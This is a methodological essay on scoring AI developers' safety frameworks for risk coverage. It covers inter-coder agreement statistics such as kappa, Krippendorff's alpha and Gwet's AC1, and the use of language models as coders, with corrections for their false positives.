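Combining content with enforcement also produces odd comparisons. The EU's AI Act averaged 1.3 on alignment and control, a point below Anthropic's voluntary policy. The Act is binding, but the policy has more specific provisions on the subject. Two separate codes would show this difference. One would record what the document requires, and the other whether it is backed by internal oversight, an outside audit, a legal penalty or nothing. A voluntary framework could then get full marks for its content without appearing to be legally binding.

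### When one score combines coverage with explanation

Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI at 63% and Google DeepMind at 43% for classifying known risks, even though only Google DeepMind covered all four suggested domains. Each figure is the average of the scores on two criteria. The companies tied on the criterion for coverage, so OpenAI's lead came from the other criterion and not from its finer breakdown of autonomous AI risks.

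| Criterion | Weight | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers risks from the literature | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Justifies what it leaves out | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| **Combined** | | **63%** | **43%** |

The whole gap comes from the second criterion:

$$0.5 \times (75 - 75) + 0.5 \times (50 - 10) = 20$$

OpenAI had published five tests for including a risk and explained why it moved nuclear weapons to a research category, while Google DeepMind had explained very little. The frameworks do differ in how much they explain, but a reader who sees scores of 63% for OpenAI and 43% for Google DeepMind under the heading "classification of applicable known risks" will probably assume that OpenAI covers more of those risks.

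The tie on coverage is questionable, because the coders list harmful manipulation among the risks covered in Google DeepMind's entry and then note that "persuasion is excluded". The same remark is correct in OpenAI's entry, so the coders may have copied it from there by mistake. Correcting it wouldn't change the order, because even with 100% for coverage, Google DeepMind's combined score would be only 55%.

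The scoring rule for justification matters more. A framework can satisfy it either by giving strong reasons for its omissions or by covering every risk on the list and dividing loss of control into narrower risks. The second option makes sense because a company that leaves nothing out has no omissions to justify. Google DeepMind covers the whole list, and the coders commend it for breaking down loss of control. It should have received a high score under a literal reading of the rule, and a score of 75% or more would have put it ahead of OpenAI.

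The coders gave the company 10% because it hadn't explained why it considered only one form of loss of control and not others, such as models copying themselves. That criticism is defensible, since the company's breakdown of the risk was thin. But the company included all four domains and still scored twenty percentage points lower than one that omitted manipulation.

A framework that omits a risk can still satisfy the coverage criterion if it scores above 50% for justification, so a good explanation can count towards both criteria. OpenAI scored exactly 50% for justification and so narrowly missed qualifying. An analyst who wants to compare breadth should use the coverage scores alone and report the explanations separately.

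### Describing a process and designing it well

Stelling and colleagues point out that their criteria require only that a framework describe a process, so a company could score well by committing to an outside audit even if it chose auditors with too little expertise or independence to be useful. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 scored 75% for external audits, although it limited the reviews to whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether they had worked.

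The definitions of the higher scores seem to cover more than the coders could assess. A score of 90%, for example, means that "implementation appears complete, robust, and mature". The coders read only the frameworks, so they could judge only how complete and mature the description was. A company with poor practices but a well-written framework could score 90% as easily as one that had spent years testing its safeguards.

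Some of the 65 criteria go a little further and require evidence that a measure is good enough, but few frameworks include any. The highest score for showing that safeguards against misuse would meet their standard was 25%. Six companies received it, mostly for describing how they would test the safeguards rather than for reporting results. These scores also depend on what each company chose to publish.

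Alaga and colleagues' rubric tries to measure quality directly. Under its credibility criterion, graders judge how likely a framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it. They are supposed to base this on the evidence and not on comparison with other companies, so a framework could copy the best practice in the industry and still get a poor grade. This is closer to what most readers want to know, but Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively, and that this may limit how many people could credibly apply them. Stelling and colleagues' criteria are easier to check against the text. Anyone can confirm, for example, that Anthropic's 2025 policy set the timing of its tests by both the calendar and computing power, which is the basis for its perfect score, but that score does not measure whether the tests would have caught a dangerous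 model.

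## Measuring agreement between human coders

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree with some of their scores, because the boundary between levels such as 25% and 50% isn't always sharp. Giving a framework 50% instead of 25% for covering known risks would add 1.25 points to the company's total, which is more than the one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind.

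Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which coders working independently give the same cells the same codes. If it is low, a company's score depends partly on who coded its framework.

### Coding separately before discussing

Analysts need to measure agreement before the coders discuss their codes. Once two coders have settled their differences, they agree on every cell, however often they disagreed at first. One may have found a passage the other missed, or a junior coder may have deferred to a senior one. Either way, this 100% agreement is no evidence that a third person with the same codebook would choose the same codes.

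In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the #Keep4o backlash among ChatGPT users, the two coders calculated their agreement before meeting to reconcile their codes. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) were stricter in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They each coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies without a practice round or any discussion of difficult cases, because talking could have given them shared interpretations that weren't in the codebook.

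Some researchers prefer to code by consensus. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) gives no agreement figure for its two coders, who worked in a shared spreadsheet. It argues that such a figure would measure how ambiguous a definition was at the time, not the quality of the final definition. This is a good reason not to judge a study by its draft codebook, but agreement can still be measured once the codebook is finished, by having two people separately code documents they haven't discussed.

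### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cells to which both coders gave the same code:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{cells with the same code}}{\text{cells coded by both}}$$

Suppose two coders read one framework against the 24 subdomains of the MIT list, mark each as covered or not covered, and agree on 22. Their percent agreement is 22/24, or 91.7%. Much of that agreement may be due to chance, because coders who mark few subdomains as covered will agree on most of them even if they pick those few at random.

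Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each coder used the "covered" code as many times as they actually did, but placed it at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

If each coder marks three subdomains as covered and they share two of these, then

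$$p_e = \left(\frac{3}{24}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{21}{24}\right)^2 \approx 0.781, \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{0.917 - 0.781}{1 - 0.781} \approx 0.62$$

If each marks twelve and they share eleven, they still agree on 22 of 24, but chance agreement falls to 0.5:

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.917 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} \approx 0.83$$

Two coders could easily report the same coverage for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework while disagreeing about which risks it covers. Coggins and colleagues credited the framework with some evaluation of 3 of the 24 risk subdomains, including governance failure. A second coder might accept the other two but replace governance failure with AI system security. Both would report 12.5% coverage, so matching percentages are weak evidence that two coders read a document the same way.

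### Ordered scales and larger teams

On a scale from 0 to 2, ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between 0 and 2 as no worse than one between 1 and 2. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

In this formula, $o_{ij}$ is the share of cells that the first coder codes $i$ and the second codes $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. The penalty $w_{ij}$ is zero when the codes match. Linear weights set it to the number of steps between the codes, and quadratic weights square that number.

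The analyst must choose the weights, and the choice can matter a lot. Suppose two coders use the crude codebook from the Alder, Birch and Cedar example, in which 1 is a mention and 2 is full treatment. Across 24 risks, they agree on fourteen 0s, three 1s and three 2s. On the other four, one coder gives a 1 and the other a 2, and each coder gives the 2 twice.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Kappa without weights | 0.71 |
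| Kappa with linear weights | 0.80 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.87 |
| Kappa if codes 1 and 2 both count as covered | 1.00 |
| Kappa if only code 2 counts as covered | 0.49 |

The last two rows matter most for a breadth figure. These coders agree perfectly about which risks the framework mentions, but not very well about which it treats fully. An analyst who counts only full treatment as coverage and reports a weighted kappa of 0.87 would greatly overstate how well the coders agree on coverage. Recalculating agreement after applying the minimum code that counts as coverage avoids this problem.

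Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected from the overall mix of codes}}$$

Krippendorff's alpha is usually close to kappa when there are two coders and yes-or-no codes. In the two cases above, it is 0.63 and 0.84. Its advantage is that it also works with any number of coders, with ordered scales, and when some coders have skipped cells.

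A single agreement figure for three or more coders can hide one who differs from the rest, so comparing pairs is also useful. In *Intrinsic group behaviour* (2017), three coders judged the ages of pedestrians. The first and third reached kappas between 0.81 and 0.87, but every pair that included the second coder scored below 0.6.

### Where the cut-offs come from

The most familiar labels for kappa come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". *Intrinsic group behaviour* uses these bands but states that there is no sound mathematical way to judge the numbers. In his textbook on content analysis, Klaus Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.800, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

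These conventions can conflict. When each coder marks three subdomains as covered and two of them match, their kappa of 0.62 is "substantial", but their alpha of 0.63 is too low even for tentative conclusions. Krippendorff's standard is also hard to meet. Of the 14 tasks that Nakamura and colleagues coded, one reached 0.8 and two more passed 0.667, though a trained team would probably have done better.

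Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) raise a more basic objection to cut-offs in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*. They describe the usual practice as improving the codebook until agreement reaches about 70–80%, then ignoring the remaining disagreement. They argue that this is unsafe unless agreement is nearly perfect. In one of their examples, 70% of documents truly belong to a category. Two coders who are right 80% and 90% of the time report 62% and 66%. Both estimates are too low, so averaging them doesn't help.

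Grimmer and colleagues also show how agreement limits accuracy. If two coders agree on a share $a$ of the documents, and each is equally accurate for every category, their average accuracy can be at most

$$\frac{1 + a}{2}$$

If two coders agree on 22 of 24 subdomains, their average accuracy is at most 23 of 24. At least one coder must be wrong on each of the two disputed subdomains, so they make at least two errors between them, an average of one each. Their true accuracy could be much lower, because they may also agree on a wrong code.

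Even this small error rate can distort a coverage figure. Suppose a framework really covers three of the 24 subdomains, and a coder judges covered and uncovered ones correctly 23 times out of 24. The coder will on average mark

$$3 \times \frac{23}{24} + 21 \times \frac{1}{24} = 3.75$$

subdomains as covered, which gives 15.6% instead of 12.5%. The errors don't cancel out because there are seven times as many chances to credit a risk wrongly as to miss one.

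### When few risks are covered

Kappa is often low when one code is rare, as "covered" usually is on a long list of risks. Two of the tasks that Nakamura and colleagues coded show how large the effect of a rare code can be. For texts about commercial issues, average agreement between pairs of coders was 90.0% and alpha was 0.37. For fiscal policy, agreement was 88.0% and alpha was 0.73. Fewer than 14% of the labels in the commercial task were positive, and with so few, changing one can shift alpha greatly.

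Statisticians call a low kappa alongside high agreement the kappa paradox. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes this combination as "highly contradictory", which seems too harsh for coverage studies. Two coders may agree that a framework omits twenty obviously irrelevant risks and still disagree about the few it might cover. In that case, a low kappa is a useful warning.

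The best-known remedy is AC1, by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains:

$$p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k (1 - \pi_k)$$

$K$ is the number of possible codes, and $\pi_k$ is the average share of cells to which the coders gave code $k$. This estimate of chance agreement can't exceed 50%, so a rare code no longer pushes it towards 100%. The table compares AC1 with kappa when two coders each mark three of 24 risks as covered.

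| Covered risks they share | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Coverage each reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 0.62 | 0.89 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 83.3% | 0.24 | 0.79 | 12.5% |
| 0 | 75.0% | −0.14 | 0.68 | 12.5% |

In the bottom row, AC1 is 0.68 even though the coders never agree that a risk is covered. The value is correct because they agree on eighteen omissions, but it could badly mislead someone who wants to know which risks a framework covers.

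Researchers also tend to apply the Landis and Koch labels to AC1, although its values aren't comparable with kappa's. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* gives an example from the diagnosis of personality disorders. On the same ratings by one pair of clinicians, kappa was 0.565 ("moderate") and AC1 was 0.757 ("substantial"), so an analyst could make a study look more reliable just by switching statistics.

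*Lumen* (2021), a study of influence techniques in text, adds an index by Perreault and Leigh, partly on the grounds that traditional measures don't treat two zeros as agreement. Kappa does count shared zeros, but corrects for the number expected by chance. With two codes, the Perreault and Leigh index depends only on percent agreement, so it would be 0.91 whether the coders agreed on two of three covered risks or eleven of twelve.

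Percent agreement is sometimes the only option because kappa is undefined. If both coders find that none of the twelve frameworks mentions labour market disruption, observed and expected agreement are both 100%, and kappa is zero divided by zero. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) deals with such cases by requiring 90% raw agreement for codes that apply to at least 85% of items, but uses kappa for rarer codes. One code that applied to 11.7% of items failed despite 90% agreement because its kappa was only 0.53.

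For coverage studies, percent agreement and either kappa or alpha are enough if the analyst also reports how many risks each coder marked as covered and how many they marked in common. These counts (for example, three each and two in common) are easier to understand than any of the coefficients.

### What published studies did

None of the four assessments in the table gives an agreement statistic where it describes its method.

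| Study | Who assigned the scores | What happened to differences | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | One initial scorer per criterion, then two reviewers | The team revised scores until disagreements were "minimal" | Quotations and reasons for all 780 scores |
| Coggins and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | All 24 codes, with endnotes on four |
| *Most AI governance doesn't govern* | One person | Not applicable | Excerpts and reasons |
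| Future of Life Institute | Seven experts, not all in every domain | The institute averaged the grades | The evidence, but not individual grades |

At SaferAI, one researcher gave the initial scores for identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another did so for governance. Two more then reviewed everything for sound reasoning and consistency between companies. This review probably caught many mistakes, but the reviewers started from somebody else's scores, so even a count of their objections would not measure independent agreement. The study's method and limitations sections don't give such a count or explain how few disagreements qualified as "minimal".

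Coggins and colleagues call their method "replicable", but don't say how many of the six co-authors coded the framework or whether anyone repeated the work. Readers can use the endnotes to challenge particular codes, including the doubtful one for governance failure, but can't tell from them how often another coder would reach the same result.

In *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, Covi Franklin scored all 609 cells alone, so there was no second set of codes to compare. Giving doubtful cases the lower score may have made the scoring more consistent, but Franklin still had to decide which cases were doubtful.

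For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected the best data for measuring agreement. It sent the same evidence to seven experts in AI and its governance, who gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. For safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but the panel did the grading, and each reviewer could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades and kept individual grades confidential.

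An average can't show whether the experts agreed. Two reviewers who both give a company a C produce the same average as one who gives it a B and one who gives it a D. The institute could publish the range of grades, or calculate alpha, which allows for reviewers who skipped a domain. It could do either without breaking confidentiality, which may help reviewers grade candidly. A low alpha wouldn't necessarily mean that anyone had misread the evidence, because the reviewers chose their own weights and could read a framework identically but grade it differently.

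### Published reasons or a second coder

Published quotations let readers check a particular score, which no agreement statistic can do. For example, SaferAI's remarks about whether Google DeepMind covers manipulation contradict each other, and readers can see this only because the team published its reasoning.

Quotations are much less helpful for finding omissions. If a coder overlooks a passage about nuclear weapons and enters a zero, there is nothing to quote, and a reader would have to search the framework to discover the mistake. A second coder working independently has a fair chance of finding the passage. Length is also a problem, since Stelling and colleagues wrote more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions, which few people will read in full.

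An independent coder is also valuable when the first team has a connection to a company it is scoring. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework and discloses this in its study, where G42 came third. Nothing suggests that the connection affected the score, but a second set of scores from outside SaferAI would let readers check.

Double coding can miss errors that both coders make. If a codebook tells them to treat any mention of "oversight" as coverage of governance failure, they may agree perfectly even though the measure is poor. Publishing the quotations would let readers spot this quickly.

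Ideally a study would both quote the text behind its codes and measure agreement between coders. If there is only time for one, the choice should depend on the claim. Quotations better support a claim that a particular framework lacks a particular safeguard. A ranking or an industry average depends on hundreds of small judgments that no reader will check individually, so it needs evidence that another coder would make similar ones.

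### Lessons from party manifestos

Political scientists have coded party manifestos since 1979, and their experience is a warning against relying on discussion and expertise alone. The standard scheme has 56 categories in seven domains, according to *Manifestos and ideology* (2022). Volkens (2002) recounts in *Manifesto Coding Instructions* that, in the project's early years, researchers each collected their own data and relied on intensive discussion to keep the coding reliable. The project later hired coders.

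Nearly all the manifestos still had only one coder. In *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) tested how this affected the data. They asked trained coders to code sample manifestos from the project, then compared the results with one another and with the project's official codes. They used these comparisons to estimate how often coders misclassified text from each category and how those errors affected the project's widely used left–right scale.

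They concluded that misclassification was a "serious and systemic" problem and that the project should significantly simplify its scheme. The project was mature and had written instructions, and researchers had used its data extensively for years. Studies of safety frameworks are newer, and there is little reason to assume their coders are more consistent.

The comparison with manifesto coding isn't exact. Manifesto coders assign every statement to a category and count how often each category appears, so one mistake in a long document changes the totals only slightly. In a coverage matrix, a single misread sentence can change a cell from uncovered to covered. But a coder who misreads one sentence about cyberattacks will probably find other sentences that support the same code.

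Researchers doing a coverage study can code at the finer level first and then merge only the categories that the coders confuse, so they don't need to simplify their lists in advance.

Five years later, Mikhaylov, Laver, Benoit and two other researchers argued in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (Benoit, Conway et al., 2016) that expert-coded data are inherently difficult to replicate or check for reliability. They got comparable results from large numbers of non-experts. Their method may not transfer easily to safety frameworks, whose thresholds and safeguards often refer to other parts of the document. Nakamura and colleagues also found that crowd workers agreed with the study's three coders less than those coders agreed with one another. But an expert panel still needs to show how well its members agree, just as any other group of coders does.

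### A procedure for coverage studies

A small team can measure agreement properly without doubling the work of the whole study:

1. **Pilot the codebook.** Two coders separately code a few frameworks, including a detailed one and a sparse one, then compare their codes and discuss every difference.
2. **Revise the rules.** For each disagreement, they decide whether someone overlooked a passage or the definition allowed both readings. Only the second kind calls for a new rule.
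3. **Double-code new material.** With the codebook fixed, both coders work independently on cells that they haven't discussed.
4. **Calculate agreement, then reconcile.** The team keeps both original sets of codes, so that readers can see what changed.
5. **Report the results by category.** For each risk, the study gives the number of frameworks that both coders marked as covered, that only one did, and that neither did.

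Piloting and revising a codebook can greatly improve agreement. In *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, two coders coded the same 30 items and required a kappa of at least 0.60 for most categories. After they amended the codebook, kappa rose from 0.26 to 0.61 for one category and from 0.30 to 0.71 for another. Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases to the codebook for their task on an adversary's domestic politics, and alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. However, they recoded the same texts, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones. *Lumen* avoided this problem by using practice rounds of 20 and 40 texts before a separate reliability sample of 260.

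There are so few safety frameworks that a team can easily use them all in the pilot. Older versions are good practice material if the relevant passages have since changed. For the main sample, 30 random cells (framework-risk pairs) would be too few, because at 12.5% coverage only about four would be covered. If the codes are yes or no, two people can reasonably code all 288 cells for twelve frameworks and 24 risks. For a study with 780 detailed scores, a sample is more realistic, but it should include several frameworks for every criterion.

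Even full double coding gives only twelve cells per risk, so a kappa for each category would be unstable. Counts are more informative. Suppose both coders credit two frameworks with covering governance failure, and the first coder credits four more that the second does not. The first coder is reading the category more broadly, and the team should fix the definition. If each coder had instead credited two frameworks that the other rejected, ambiguous passages or oversights would be more likely causes.

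Some disagreements will remain because the text supports both readings. Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the result twice, counting every ambiguous case first as a zero and then as a one. The coders who marked three risks each, with two in common, disagree on two risks. If both risks remain ambiguous after discussion, the framework covers between 2 and 4 of the 24 risks, or 8.3% to 16.7%, even though each coder originally reported 12.5%.

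## Using language models as coders

Two people can code 288 cells by hand, but coding 1,000 documents against the same 24 risks means filling 24,000 cells. For collections of that size, researchers now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### How the pipeline works

The researcher writes a prompt containing the document, a definition of each category and the scale. The model returns a code for each category, with a quotation from the document and a reason. People then check a sample of the results.

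Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, published a complete prompt of this kind. The three researchers, who work at the Japan AI Safety Institute, instructed the model to list every activity in an AI policy document and assign each one to one of 15 categories. For every activity, the model also had to provide:

- a page number and a word-for-word excerpt
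- a score from 1 (strong opposition to the activity) to 5 (strong support)
- its confidence, from 0 to 1
- reasons that cite the excerpt

If its confidence in the category was below 0.6, the model had to name the next best one.

A short program can catch invented quotations by checking that each one appears in the document. It can't determine whether a genuine quotation fits the category or detect omissions, which are as hard to spot as they are with human coders.

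### The MIT and CSET governance mapping

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET have used such a pipeline on AGORA, the archive of AI laws and policies. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, October 2025) describes the pilot. According to CSET, the team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950 documents. The model coded the documents against the MIT list of 24 risks and other lists, such as industry sectors.

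CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an April 2026 update that extended the work to more than 1,000 documents. A post of the same title in the Substack newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven reports that the team also replaced its five-point scale with a more reliable three-point one and revised the prompts to make the model less overconfident.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of coverage. A document scores 1 if it doesn't mention the risk, 2 if it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it gives comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. It isn't clear how to score a document that describes one specific measure in one sentence.

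Hung and colleagues used the codes for 684 US federal documents. The table shows some of the most and least covered risks.

| Risk subdomain | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 |
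| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 |

These figures don't show what AI developers cover. The full collection consists mostly of US government documents, many of them proposals that never became law. The project is useful to people studying safety frameworks as a test of the method.

The pilot is still an incomplete test of language models as coders. Neither CSET's announcement nor the footnote in which Hung and colleagues describe the pilot gives agreement figures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that it uses spot-checks to find misclassifications and that a systematic validation study is under way.

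Six documents are also too few to reveal a problem with a single category. If none of the six covered a particular risk, a model that wrongly marks 39% of uncovered documents as covered would still have a 5% chance of coding all six correctly.

### The "governance failure" error

In the pilot, governance failure was among the three most covered risks, along with system security and lack of transparency. The model tended to count laws that set up oversight boards, and similar documents, as covering governance failure even if nothing in them concerned how oversight might fail. Such documents share much of their vocabulary with the MIT definition of governance failure.

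The MIT AI Risk Initiative rejected the result on one dashboard, but another of its dashboards still lists governance failure among the most covered risks, with a warning.

Hung and colleagues' scoring rules address this error. A description of governance structures counts only if the document explicitly describes how those structures might fail or become ineffective. Governance failure still ranked second for mentions and first for good coverage. The model may have applied the rule correctly, since legislators do write about gaps in oversight, or too loosely. Finding out would require measuring the error rate for that category, and Hung and colleagues leave more extensive validation to future work.

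People also make this mistake, as Coggins and colleagues did with OpenAI's framework, but a model can repeat it in every document it codes. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey describe accountability measures, so a model making this mistake could mark governance failure as covered in all twelve. Each error would add 1/24, or about 4 percentage points, to the framework's breadth.

### Why false positives matter most for rare risks

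Sensitivity and specificity measure a coder's accuracy on a yes-or-no code. Sensitivity is the share of truly covered cases that the coder marks as covered, and specificity is the share of truly uncovered cases that the coder marks as uncovered.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 documents cover a risk, and that a model has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. It finds 95 of the 100, but also wrongly marks 90 of the other 900. Measured coverage is therefore

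$$p = 0.95 \times 0.10 + (1 - 0.90) \times 0.90 = 18.5\%$$

The model's coverage figure is nearly twice the true one, and almost half of the documents it marked as covered were coded wrongly. It still gave the right code to 905 of the 1,000 documents, so a study could truthfully report 90.5% accuracy.

The same error rates do much less damage when a risk is common:

| True coverage | Measured coverage | Share of positive codes that are wrong |
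|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 91% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 49% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 1% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the point at which the bias changes direction. With these error rates, the model overstates coverage when true coverage is below two-thirds and understates it above that. Most risks on a long list have true coverage well below two-thirds.

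Real error rates vary between categories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked none of the 684 federal documents as mentioning AI welfare. A 1% false positive rate would have produced about seven such marks, so its specificity for AI welfare must be close to 100%. It found governance failure in 39% of the documents, and many of those could be false positives.

Differences in specificity between risks can reverse their ranking. Suppose governance failure has a true coverage of 10% and another risk has 30%, and sensitivity is 95% for both. If specificity is 70% for governance failure and 95% for the other risk, measured coverage will be 36.5% for governance failure and 32% for the other risk.

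### Correcting the measured figure

If the error rates are known, an analyst can work backwards from measured coverage $p$ to true coverage $\pi$:

$$\pi = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, it is just the equation for measured coverage rearranged. In the example, it recovers the true figure:

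$$\pi = \frac{0.185 + 0.90 - 1}{0.95 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.085}{0.85} = 10\%$$

The correction has several conditions:

- Sensitivity and specificity must add up to more than 1, which means that the model does better than guessing. If the sum is only slightly above 1, the result becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.
- The error rates must be the same in the full collection as in the human-coded sample used to estimate them. The share of covered documents can differ.
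- The human codes must be right. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure.
- The sample must be large enough to estimate both rates.

The second condition is easy to break. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's sorting of pairs of reviewers' comments into similar and not similar. On 164 test pairs, the model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Applying those rates to 65,704 pairs assumes that they hold for all of them, which the paper lists as a limitation. An error rate measured on federal bills may not hold for company frameworks, which are long and describe internal committees in detail.

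The precision of the corrected figure depends on how many documents people code. If they code 100 of the 1,000 documents in the example, and ten of those cover the risk, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a corrected figure of 10%, plus or minus about 7 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because uncovered documents are much more common than covered ones.

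Corrected coverage of governance failure in the federal documents depends heavily on specificity, which is unknown. If sensitivity is 95%, measured coverage of 39% implies true coverage of 34% at 90% specificity and 14% at 70% specificity.

The correction also doesn't identify which codes are wrong, and it works badly for small collections. If the model marks one of twelve frameworks as covering a risk, the formula estimates coverage at minus 2%. With so few documents, people should check every cell themselves. The model can still help as an extra coder that finds passages they overlooked.

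### Whether models follow the codebook

*Codebook LLMs* (2024) warns that a model may rely on the general idea of a concept it learned in training, even when the prompt defines the concept in detail. This would fit the governance failure error, since a model that ignored the definition and relied on the category's title would probably credit almost any text about governance.

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested how far models depend on a codebook's written rules by having four fairly small open models sort news reports into 15 kinds of political event. For example, the codebook counts announcing a hunger strike as a threat, holding one as a protest, and ending one as yielding. A coder of safety frameworks has to make similar distinctions between a company that promises a threshold, one that has a threshold, and one that has dropped it.

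Fuller instructions helped a good deal. He and colleagues measured performance with macro-F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned cases, counts every category equally, and reaches 1 for perfect coding. The average rose from 0.457 with category names alone to 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with examples and rules for difficult cases. But when they reversed the order of the entries in the fullest codebook, 21.2% of the codes changed on a subset of 312 cases, although none should have because the definitions were the same.

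They also swapped the category names so that each had a different definition, and the models performed poorly. This is weaker evidence that the models relied on the names, because parts of the prompt still used the names in their original sense, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

Coverage researchers can run similar tests with little effort before any human coding. They can reverse the list of risks, or replace a label such as "governance failure" with "category 17" so that the model has only the definition to go on. If many codes change, the model isn't applying the definitions reliably. A model that passes could still be wrong, because it may misread a definition the same way every time.

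### Different models, different conclusions

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when researchers draw conclusions from codes assigned by language models. It uses "LLM hacking" to describe cases where a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not. The term is modelled on "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

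Researchers collected 37 coding tasks from published social science research and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the one from human labels.

Even the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest did so about half the time. Some tasks led to wrong conclusions more than half the time even with accuracy scores (F1) above 0.93. Tasks that human coders found easy to agree on were no less prone to these errors.

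Researchers could easily manipulate results deliberately through their choice of model and prompt. In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the share was still about 70%.

An analyst who asks whether frameworks cover more risks in 2026 than in 2025 may find a rise with one prompt and none with another, and may be tempted to report the more interesting result. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

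The strongest model Baumann and colleagues tested was GPT-4o, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes. Prompts may also matter more than they seem to in this study. They accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the study's statistical model explained, but that model explained only 15% of the total variation, and Baumann and colleagues note that some of the benefit of a good prompt may show up as higher accuracy instead.

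The most useful result for a small team is that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, while mixing human and model labels without correction gave 30–40%. However, such a small sample will miss many real differences. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but increased missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

### Why agreement among models isn't enough

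Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models, for example by majority vote. This works well if the models make unrelated mistakes. Suppose three models each wrongly mark 10% of uncovered cells. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

of uncovered cells. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong in 10%, and the models agree perfectly. Shared mistakes are likely, because models learn from much of the same public text and receive the same ambiguous definitions.

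Semitsu and colleagues had five models rate the similarity of pairs of AI policy documents from 0 to 5, and compared the ratings with those of three experts. On average, the models' scores differed from the experts' by 1 to 2 points. Semitsu and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the prompt, which had no detailed scoring guide or examples. They describe the experts as agreeing closely, although the standard deviation of the experts' scores was above one point in 8 of 30 comparisons. The experts also worked from passages and summaries that models had produced, so they could easily have missed anything the models left out.

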